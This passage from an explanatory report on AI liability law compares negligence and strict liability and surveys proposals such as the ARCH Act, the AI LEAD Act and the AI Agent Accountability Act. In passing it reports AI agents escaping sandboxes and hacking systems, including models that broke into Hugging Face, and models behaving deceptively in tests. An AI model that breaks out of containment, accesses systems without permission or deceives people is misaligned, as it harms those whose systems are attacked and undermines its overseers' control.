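Under a negligence rule, extra care also makes the developer less likely to be liable if harm occurs. If courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care and never make mistakes, the developer can spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the $60 million total for the basic regime. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could make this argument to its executives. Under strict liability, they could not promise that good safety practices would protect the company from bankruptcy.

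The advantage depends heavily on how courts behave. If the developer is certain to lose in court with the basic regime, the advanced one is worth buying only if the chance of losing with it is below 40 percent:

$50 million + (p × $25 million) < $60 million, so p < 0.4

A developer might not expect good odds from a jury after a $200 billion catastrophe. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) responds to the legal scholar Kevin Frazier, who thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because norms for AI are still new. If Frazier is right about the norms, developers will also find it hard to predict what a court would consider reasonable.

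A stricter negligence standard could make developers less careful. Society would gain most from the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. But if courts required it, the developer would return to the basic regime, which would cost it $60 million including expected liability, compared with $200 million for the comprehensive regime. Ramakrishnan writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes. By his own figures, though, the incentive is too small for the comprehensive one, because avoiding all liability is worth at most $50 million to a developer that already has the basic regime.

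Richer companies have more to lose, so under strict liability a developer would choose the advanced regime once its assets exceeded $8 billion and the comprehensive one once they exceeded $37.5 billion. The problem is therefore worst among smaller developers, but a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt any of them. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways, each with a 1 percent risk of disaster. One disaster would cost $1 trillion and the other $5 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to prefer the release that risks the smaller disaster, because either would bankrupt it.

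Liability can also make a company more reckless after an accident. A developer that expects to lose everything in a pending lawsuit might rush out a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule reduces this danger but does not remove it. Under that rule, the developer may still win the lawsuit and would not want to look careless in the meantime.

### Testing, records and disclosure

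A company that tests its model may produce evidence against itself. If the fine-tuner finds that its health model sometimes tells patients to stop their medicines, and releases it anyway, the test results will help an injured patient prove causation and could lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan worries that companies will respond by not testing for such failures. Makers of other dangerous products face the same temptation, but regulators often require them to test and report. AI developers are subject to much weaker rules.

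Strict liability changes these incentives without removing them.

| Company's decision | Under negligence | Under strict liability without a defect |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | Careful testing is evidence of reasonable care, but bad results show knowledge of the danger | Testing is no defence, but fixing a problem reduces future payments |
| Keep logs | Logs can prove causation, but failing to keep them may look careless | Logs can prove causation, which is the claimant's main task |
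| Publish the risks | Openness may help show care, but it may also attract lawsuits | Openness attracts lawsuits and gives no defence |

A company that pays for every injury, whether or not it was negligent, has a good reason to test its model and fix it quietly, but little reason to keep the evidence. This matters most for open-weight models, which are harder to trace than hosted ones, so either rule gives a developer some reason to choose that riskier form of release. Under negligence, a jury might at least find that choice unreasonable. Strict product liability falls between these two rules, because test results can prove a defect but careful testing is generally no defence.

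Negligence claims also reveal information. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google's Gemini. Some scholars prefer negligence because claimants have to look for such facts, and the resulting bad publicity may deter companies more than the damages. Ramakrishnan does not think this justifies making people with strong claims pay for an investigation. He adds that claimants would keep looking under a more generous rule, since evidence of serious misconduct can increase what they receive.

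Evidence from medical devices suggests that companies are right to expect lawsuits when they disclose incidents. Between 1999 and 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let makers of about 100 categories of device send some incident reports, 5.8 million in total, to a database that it kept from the public. Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits became more likely as public reports increased, but not as hidden ones did. An AI developer that can choose whether to publish incidents has the same reason to withhold them.

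Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could discourage silence by imposing extra damages on a developer that causes harm it failed to investigate or disclose, and by making directors personally liable if they did not use independent auditors before a catastrophe. He doubts that this would be enough, and wants officials or independent experts to check developers' work before anyone is hurt. In 2024 he wrote that such regulation might be premature and that tort law should be used instead, but he changed his mind because dangerous capabilities are now emerging.

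### Did product liability make products safer?

In the best-known sceptical account of the evidence, *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that customers and regulators already push companies to make widely sold products safe, so liability may add little. They rely mainly on studies of three industries in which lawsuits increased sharply.

| Product | How liability changed | What happened to safety |
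|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers' liability and defence costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rates kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability grew between 1950 and 1988 | A statistical analysis found no detectable effect on deaths |
| Vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough | Lawsuits rose from an average of 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | The vaccine stayed essentially the same |

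These studies are weaker evidence than they look. Accident rates often fall more slowly once an industry has made the easiest improvements, so the aircraft figures do not show what would have happened without the lawsuits. Car deaths nationwide also depend on drunk driving, speed and roads, which could hide a modest effect of liability. Five case studies of vehicle defects, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank, found that liability was never necessary for a safety improvement but may have hastened some. Most of this research compares more liability with less, so it cannot show whether strict liability works better than negligence.

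Polinsky and Shavell also count the cost of lawsuits. For every dollar that injured people receive, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. As is usual in economics, they leave fairness out of the comparison. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) object that product liability also lets injured people hold a wrongdoer to account, which they consider valuable in itself. Polinsky and Shavell defended their scepticism in a further reply.

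Polinsky and Shavell's argument applies only partly to AI. A chatbot that harmed many users would attract publicity, as the lawsuits against OpenAI have. But patients cannot check a health chatbot's error rate the way aircraft buyers can study safety records, and few rules govern foundation models, whereas aviation regulators set detailed standards. Polinsky and Shavell themselves think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. The cyclist and the victims of a cyberattack are in the same position.

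### Lawsuits and new products

Critics of product liability also fear that it discourages innovation. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* argues that a new product may be safer overall but carry an unfamiliar risk, and that courts may treat that risk more harshly. An example would be a self-driving car that prevents many ordinary crashes but causes a few strange ones.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a mass lawsuit, which took about seven years on average, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to the FDA to sell a new product in the same category. Competitors in that category also slowed down, by about half as much. But the companies did not cut back in other categories or file fewer patents, and new products recovered by about the second year after the lawsuits ended.

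The devices also seem to have become safer. Deaths and injuries made up a smaller share of the incidents involving devices introduced during or after the lawsuits, and safety-related patents became more common during the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo could not calculate injury rates because they did not know how many people used each device. Doctors may also have avoided giving the newer devices to their sickest patients.

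One reason for the delay is that a claimant may use a safer redesign as evidence that the old product was defective. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the Supreme Court of California allowed such evidence in strict liability cases, though California law excludes it as proof of negligence. The court thought a mass producer was unlikely to risk many more lawsuits by refusing to improve its product. The medical device results make that less certain. A company can update a hosted chatbot within days, so a seven-year delay would be much harder to excuse. However, its lawyers might still advise it to describe a safety fix as a routine update.

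Liability did more damage when it reached suppliers. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for them. Large suppliers then stopped selling materials to implant makers in general. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. Even excluding jaw and breast implants, the subjects of most of the lawsuits, implant patents fell 36 percent relative to patents for other devices. The suppliers' own patenting did not fall. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patents recovered within four or five years, though other changes may have contributed.

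Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen again, because large companies supply a general-purpose input to many small ones that could go bankrupt. If the company that fine-tuned the health chatbot went bankrupt, patients would sue the developer of the base model, and the developer might stop serving medical companies. The comparison is limited because implants brought in a tiny part of DuPont's revenue, whereas selling access to models is a large part of some AI developers' business. A developer can also monitor a hosted model and charge more for risky uses, which DuPont could not easily do with a raw material. The risk of withdrawal is greatest in small markets with expensive injuries, which might include medical advice.

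Other studies have found that liability encourages innovation. Galasso and Luo cite work from 1993 showing that large American companies with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. They had also found earlier that patenting of medical devices fell in states that had reduced doctors' liability. On balance, the evidence does not support the claim that product liability generally stifles innovation. None of it tests Weil's much broader rule, under which a developer would pay even without a defect.

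### Who would insure the harm?

Geistfeld argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that spreading losses through liability insurance, as Traynor proposed, can leave the public worse off. Many injured people already have health insurance. If AI companies become liable for far more injuries, their liability insurers will cover losses that health insurers also cover, and customers will pay for both policies. If liability without a defect prevented another $5 million of injuries a year but added $8 million to insurance costs, the people it is meant to protect would lose $3 million a year.

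Health insurers can often recover their payments from the company that caused an injury, which reduces the duplication, but doing so has its own legal costs. The argument is also weaker for people with poor health insurance and for losses that health insurance does not cover, such as years of lost earnings. It also does not apply to most of the present law, because Geistfeld objects to liability for all the harm a commercial AI system causes, not to liability for defects.

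Some companies may be unable to insure the harm at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. If an insurer adds the broadest of them to a general liability policy, the policy no longer covers bodily injury or property damage arising from generative AI. The company then has to buy separate cover or pay those claims itself.

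An insurer that covers AI can charge careless companies more and require testing, so exclusions may remove both a check on safety and a source of compensation. Exclusions also create the insolvency problem on a much smaller scale. If the fine-tuner has $500,000 in assets and no insurance for its chatbot, a patient with a $1 million claim can recover at most half from it. Under strict liability, the fine-tuner then has only half as much financial reason to prevent her stroke as a company that could pay in full.

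## Which other liability rules are proposed for harms that product liability misses?

Hugging Face would probably recover nothing in product liability for the July 2026 break-in, because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the models that attacked it. The invented chatbot injures 8 people a year even when the company has installed every worthwhile safeguard, and they would probably recover nothing either. Scholars and legislators have proposed several other rules for cases like these.

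Some scholars would treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model bill for American states that applies this approach to disasters. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act would create a federal claim based on product liability, and the AI Agent Accountability Act would hold companies responsible for hacking by their AI agents. Ramakrishnan would keep negligence but make it easier to prove. A compensation fund would pay injured people without requiring them to sue the company.

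| Proposal | Carelessness or defect | Causation | Other facts the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Neither | The activity caused the injury | The activity is uncommon and stays highly dangerous despite care |
| ARCH Act | Neither | A frontier model caused the catastrophe, including the claimant's injury | At least 100 deaths, or harm that meets another threshold |
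| AI LEAD Act | Usually one or the other | The carelessness or defect caused the harm | The defendant is a developer, or a deployer that the bill makes liable |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Recklessness by the operator, or missing safeguards by the developer | The agent's hacking caused the damage or loss | The developer knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Negligence with a malfunction rule | The malfunction is enough evidence of carelessness to reach a jury | The carelessness caused the injury | The model behaved in a clearly flawed way |
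| Different rules for different settings | Depends on the setting | Required under each liability rule | Which rule applies |
| Compensation fund | Neither | Not required for injuries on an official list | The injury and its timing match the list |

Only the fund can pay without proof of causation. Even if the law treated operating a chatbot as an abnormally dangerous activity, the patient who stopped her anticoagulant would still have to prove that the advice caused her stroke.

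### Is advanced AI like blasting?

The rule for abnormally dangerous activities grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner was liable although he had not been careless himself. Under the Third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

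In *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (The Conversation, 2026), business law professor Deven Desai applies *Rylands* to AI that escapes from a sandbox, an environment isolated from other computers. The comparison fits the Hugging Face break-in well because the reservoir's owner in *Rylands* had not sold anything either. But the American rule covers physical harm, and Hugging Face's main loss may be the cost of investigating the attack and securing its systems.

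Weil would apply the rule to advanced AI more broadly, and the law professor Renee Henson defended it for catastrophic harms in a 2024 article. The requirement that the activity be uncommon is a serious obstacle for both. An official comment to the Third Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains as being in common usage because they run to most buildings in a community, even if a single company operates them. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users seems to be in common usage in much the same way, even though only a few companies train frontier models.

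Desai replies that most people do not have access to a rogue AI. This argument works for an experimental agent that escapes from a laboratory, but not for the clinic's health chatbot. Ramakrishnan adds that the argument will weaken as more developers, including some outside the United States, build models with dangerous capabilities. Claimants would have a better chance in states that follow the older Second Restatement, which treats common usage as only one of six factors.

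Courts also tend to apply the rule to people who carry on a dangerous activity, not to those who supply the equipment. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Supreme Court of Oregon refused to apply it to a gunmaker because the danger came from improper use of the gun. By that reasoning, a developer that releases a model resembles a company that makes explosives, and the rule is less likely to apply to it than to a developer that runs its own agents.

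Some courts first ask whether negligence liability would be adequate. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), thousands of gallons of a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner declined to impose strict liability on the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical, because care could have prevented that kind of leak. Weil's best answer is that care cannot yet prevent some kinds of AI behaviour.

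The rule could apply only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that finds weaknesses in simple code is less dangerous than one that finds them in sophisticated code, which is less dangerous than one that can attack a power grid on its own. But he sees no deep difference in kind between these abilities, and courts already judge how much caution each one requires under negligence law. A legislature could avoid this problem by defining the harm instead of the capability.

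### The ARCH Act

The ARCH Act does exactly that. It declares the development, training and release of frontier models abnormally dangerous, so claimants would not have to argue about common usage. But it imposes liability only for catastrophic harm, which means one of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of another asset whose loss would be debilitating to the state
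- more than $1 billion in property damage

Deaths and injuries can come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of one developer's models. Property damage also adds up over 12 months.

The bill covers developers that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a figure that each state can adjust. A frontier model must be able to work in at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and to cause catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of the bill, describes the computing threshold as a test for models, but the bill applies it to developers. A company that has passed the threshold once would therefore be covered for its smaller models too, while one that built an equally dangerous model with less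 computing might never be covered.

A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. Every frontier developer that contributed to the model would be liable for the full amount. The bill exempts deployers, cloud providers, universities and ordinary users, although people could still sue them under other laws. It voids contracts that make smaller companies cover a frontier developer's liability. A developer that publishes its model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those other people cause with altered versions.

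The Future of Life Institute overstates the difficulty of proving negligence or a defect when it calls this an "impossible burden" because the evidence is inside a few laboratories. An outside expert with access to a model can show a great deal by testing it. The ARCH Act also creates a new burden for people injured one at a time. The invented chatbot, without its safeguard, seriously injures 20 people in 100 million conversations. It would need 2.5 billion conversations a year to injure 500, the minimum for a claim under the Act. Even then, a claimant would have to prove that the company's models had injured 499 other people as well as herself.

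Victims are easier to count after a single disaster, such as an attack on a power grid, but they still have to trace the disaster to a particular developer's model. The developer could also blame the attacker. The Institute's example, a bioweapon, also requires someone to release it, but the bill contains nothing on whether a deliberate crime ends the developer's liability.

The high threshold largely avoids Ramakrishnan's objection that strict liability would drive out useful products like the programming tutor, because a few thefts would not meet the threshold. People with smaller injuries could still bring negligence and product liability claims, which the bill preserves. Insolvency is a harder problem, because a developer is most likely to go bankrupt after a catastrophe.

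### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. According to *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, the act would classify AI systems as products. Claimants would then avoid the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product or a service.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) notes that the bill makes developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care" that is a proximate cause of harm. The bill also allows claims over defective and unreasonably dangerous products. The patient would therefore still have to prove much the same things as in an ordinary lawsuit where a court had accepted that the chatbot was a product.

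The *AI LEAD Act*, as posted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, has separate sections on developers and deployers. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modifies the system or deliberately misuses it, and this causes the harm. It may also be liable for the developer's product if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the chatbot case, the fine-tuner changed the model's weights, which looks like a substantial modification. The company that built the clinic's app only added a system prompt, so it might escape liability if the patient could collect from the others. California's existing law is better for the patient, because every company that supplied the defective product is liable.

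Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* replies that responsibility for AI products belongs with the companies that make them. The economic fear seems exaggerated, because the bill mostly puts into federal law duties that companies already have in many states. A better criticism is that a law based on product liability may do little for people injured by an unreleased model. No vote on the bill had been reported by early December 2026, and it will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027.

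### Rogue agents and other proposals in Congress

The Hugging Face attack prompted a more targeted proposal. On 30 September 2026, a subcommittee of the Senate's homeland security committee held a hearing on rogue agents, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*.

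*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes a US senator's bill on liability for hacking by AI agents. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. The Act generally requires that someone acted knowingly or intentionally, which is hard to prove if AI agents break into a system on their own initiative. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, raised this problem at the hearing. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, also finds that existing law may offer no clear answer.

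The hacking law is attractive for Hugging Face because it already lets victims recover the cost of responding to an attack. However, it also bars civil claims over the negligent design of software. The proposed rule for developers is close to negligence, so Congress would need to make sure that this bar does not block claims under the new rule.

Nearly any agent that writes good code can also find ways into other people's computers. Limiting liability to developers who should have known this would therefore exclude very few companies, and most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. According to Murphy, jurors decide similar questions in negligence cases, but here executives could face prison. Congress could address that concern by keeping the civil claim and requiring proof of recklessness for a criminal conviction.

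The bill's prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley is at odds with much of his party and the White House on AI regulation. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day.

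Another group of senators has discussed a federal duty of care for AI developers. Under the proposal described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This might prevent some injuries, but it would not compensate anyone unless Congress also gave victims a right to sue.

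### Could Congress override state law?

The ARCH Act and most lawsuits against AI companies depend on state law, which Congress can override. Congress considered freezing state AI regulation, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the greater threat to claimants would be a new federal statute.

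Small differences in a federal statute's wording could decide which state tort claims survive it. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), a woman fell from a motorboat and its propeller killed her. Federal law barred states from enforcing a different "law or regulation" on boat safety, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that this did not block her husband's ordinary tort claim. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery during surgery. The statute barred different state "requirements" for medical devices, and the Court held that these included the duties behind negligence and strict liability claims. Because federal regulators had approved the catheter, the patient lost those claims, and federal law gave him no other way to recover.

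A federal AI law worded like the statute in *Riegel* could therefore block the ARCH Act and many ordinary claims against AI companies. One worded like the boating statute could block the ARCH Act but probably not the patient's negligence claim. The AI LEAD Act would override conflicting state laws but allow states to give people stronger protection.

### Negligence with a malfunction rule

Claimants in most states can already sue an AI company for negligence without having to show that it sold anything. Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule would make such claims easier to prove. A claimant could reach a jury just by showing that the model's behaviour was clearly flawed. In his stronger version, the company would then have to prove that it took reasonable care.

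A claimant needs access to documents and also an expert who can explain them. Ramakrishnan points out that many independent experts on frontier models used to work for the companies that build them. Some may still own shares in those companies. Organisations that test models rely on developers for access, which gives them a reason not to testify against a developer.

In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT may have told their daughter to stop taking her medication and that this led to her death, according to The Conversation. Under the rule, if the advice was plainly wrong, her parents could bring the question of carelessness to a jury without an expert on model training. They would still have to prove that she received the advice, that it made her stop, and that she would otherwise have lived.

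The rule fits less well when an answer is wrong but reasonable. Ramakrishnan would ease the proof when a health chatbot invents plainly false information, but not when it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be mistaken. The patient could argue that telling someone with an irregular heartbeat to stop an anticoagulant is plainly wrong. But many cases will fall between plainly false and plausible, and the parties might need experts to decide whether there was a malfunction at all.

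Supporters of strict liability also object that a jury could find that the chatbot malfunctioned but the company was careful, and the patient would then get nothing. Putting the burden of persuasion on the company would make that less likely. Ramakrishnan would accept some uncompensated injuries in exchange for better incentives when a disaster could bankrupt the company.

### Fraud and break-ins by AI agents

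If a careless developer releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer usually has no negligence claim, because the developer owes no general duty to prevent purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan proposes a duty to take care not to release agents that commit fraud and other intentional wrongs.

He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which an investment bank's employee had defrauded an outside investor. New York's highest court let the investor sue the bank for negligent supervision, because the bank allegedly should have known that the employee might commit fraud. AI developers have a similar warning, since their models have behaved deceptively in tests, and many developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour.

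*Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) is the obstacle to tort liability for break-ins. A former employee had sent Intel's staff thousands of emails criticizing the company, and the Supreme Court of California held that this was not trespass because he had not damaged or disrupted Intel's computers. Under that approach, an AI agent that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it may not commit a tort, even if the owner spends heavily on finding out what happened. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts could borrow from the federal hacking law to define a new duty for developers.

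This would help Hugging Face more directly than any form of product liability. Courts have long resisted claims for financial loss because one careless act can affect an unlimited number of people. Limiting the duty to acts that would be unlawful for a human addresses part of that concern, though an agent could still defraud a million customers. Legislatures might be better placed than courts to decide how much of such a loss a developer should bear.

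For disasters, Ramakrishnan also suggests that legislatures could punish a developer for skipping a precaution that a comparable developer used. The claimant would need to show that the omission was "plausibly" a cause of the disaster. This is easier than showing that it was more likely than not a cause, but it still requires evidence of a causal link.

### Different rules for different settings

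Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, argue that no single rule will suit all AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or special legislation, depending on the setting and the type of harm. Like Ramakrishnan, they think scholars have exaggerated the problem of opacity. This is a change of emphasis for Abraham, who in 2019 expected lawsuits over automated vehicles to turn into disputes over obscure engineering failures.

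This approach might apply product liability to a self-driving car, negligence to a company's handling of its unreleased models, and strict liability to an experiment with an unusually dangerous agent. The law already works this way in hospitals, where a patient can sue a surgeon for negligence and the maker of a faulty implant under product liability.

But one foundation model can power a medical chatbot, a sales agent and a hacking tool, so each side would argue for whichever category suited it, and a claimant might not know what to prove until late in the case. She could reduce that risk by bringing several claims at once, as Garcia did against Character.AI. A uniform rule would avoid such disputes, but it would treat a mistaken diagnosis the same way as an escaped hacking agent.

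The American Law Institute is working on guidance that could help courts choose among liability rules. It announced the project in 2024, and its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the project covers only bodily injury and property damage. The Institute is writing a set of principles rather than another *Restatement* because there were too few court decisions to restate. Its recommendations will not bind courts.

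Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan are leading the drafting of the principles. Geistfeld thinks product liability should protect consumers against malfunctions, while Ramakrishnan would use malfunctions as evidence of negligence. The final principles may therefore make malfunction cases easier for claimants whichever approach prevails, but claimants would still have to prove that the malfunction caused the injury.

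### Compensation funds

The best-known American model for a fund is the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program, which Congress created in 1986 after a surge of lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine. A tax on each dose pays for it. People who believe a vaccine injured them must apply to the programme before they can sue, but they do not have to prove negligence or a defect to be compensated.

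An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and the period in which they must begin. A severe allergic reaction to a tetanus vaccine, for example, must begin within four hours. If an injury matches the table, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it, and the government must prove another cause to avoid paying. Someone with an unlisted injury still has to prove causation, but the government settles many of these claims. About 60 percent of the programme's payments come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

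A similar table for health chatbots might include a stroke within 30 days of advice to stop an anticoagulant. The patient who narrowly lost in court on causation had her stroke after nine days, so the stored conversation and her medical records would be enough to qualify.

A fund can also pay people whom a court would turn away as a group. Product A caused 40 of 140 injuries, each worth $1 million, and nobody could prove which 40. A fund that paid each injured person $250,000 would cost:

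140 × $250,000 = $35 million

That is close to the $40 million of harm the product caused, though most of the money would go to the wrong people, as it would under proportional liability.

An injury table would be much harder to write for AI than for vaccines. Doctors give a vaccine in a known dose and can study what happens next, whereas a general-purpose chatbot can contribute to almost any kind of injury. A fund could start with one type of system. In a 2019 article, Abraham and Rabin proposed a manufacturer-financed fund for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles. A victim would have to show that such a vehicle was involved in the crash, but not that a software fault caused it.

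Ramakrishnan sees a case for government compensation, especially if AI causes widespread unemployment, but he questions why it should cover only injuries from AI. A patient who has a stroke after reading bad advice in a magazine needs the same care as one who got the advice from an AI system. New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries of all kinds since 1974, and in exchange people there generally cannot sue for compensation. The scheme excludes most strokes and other illnesses, so officials still have to decide whether an accident or an illness caused a person's condition.

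Funds can also weaken the incentive to take care. If every company paid the same charge per conversation, a careless chatbot developer would pay no more than a careful one. The government could charge a higher rate to companies with more claims against them, or let the fund recover its payments from negligent companies. But to do either fairly, it would need to know which company's model caused the injuries.
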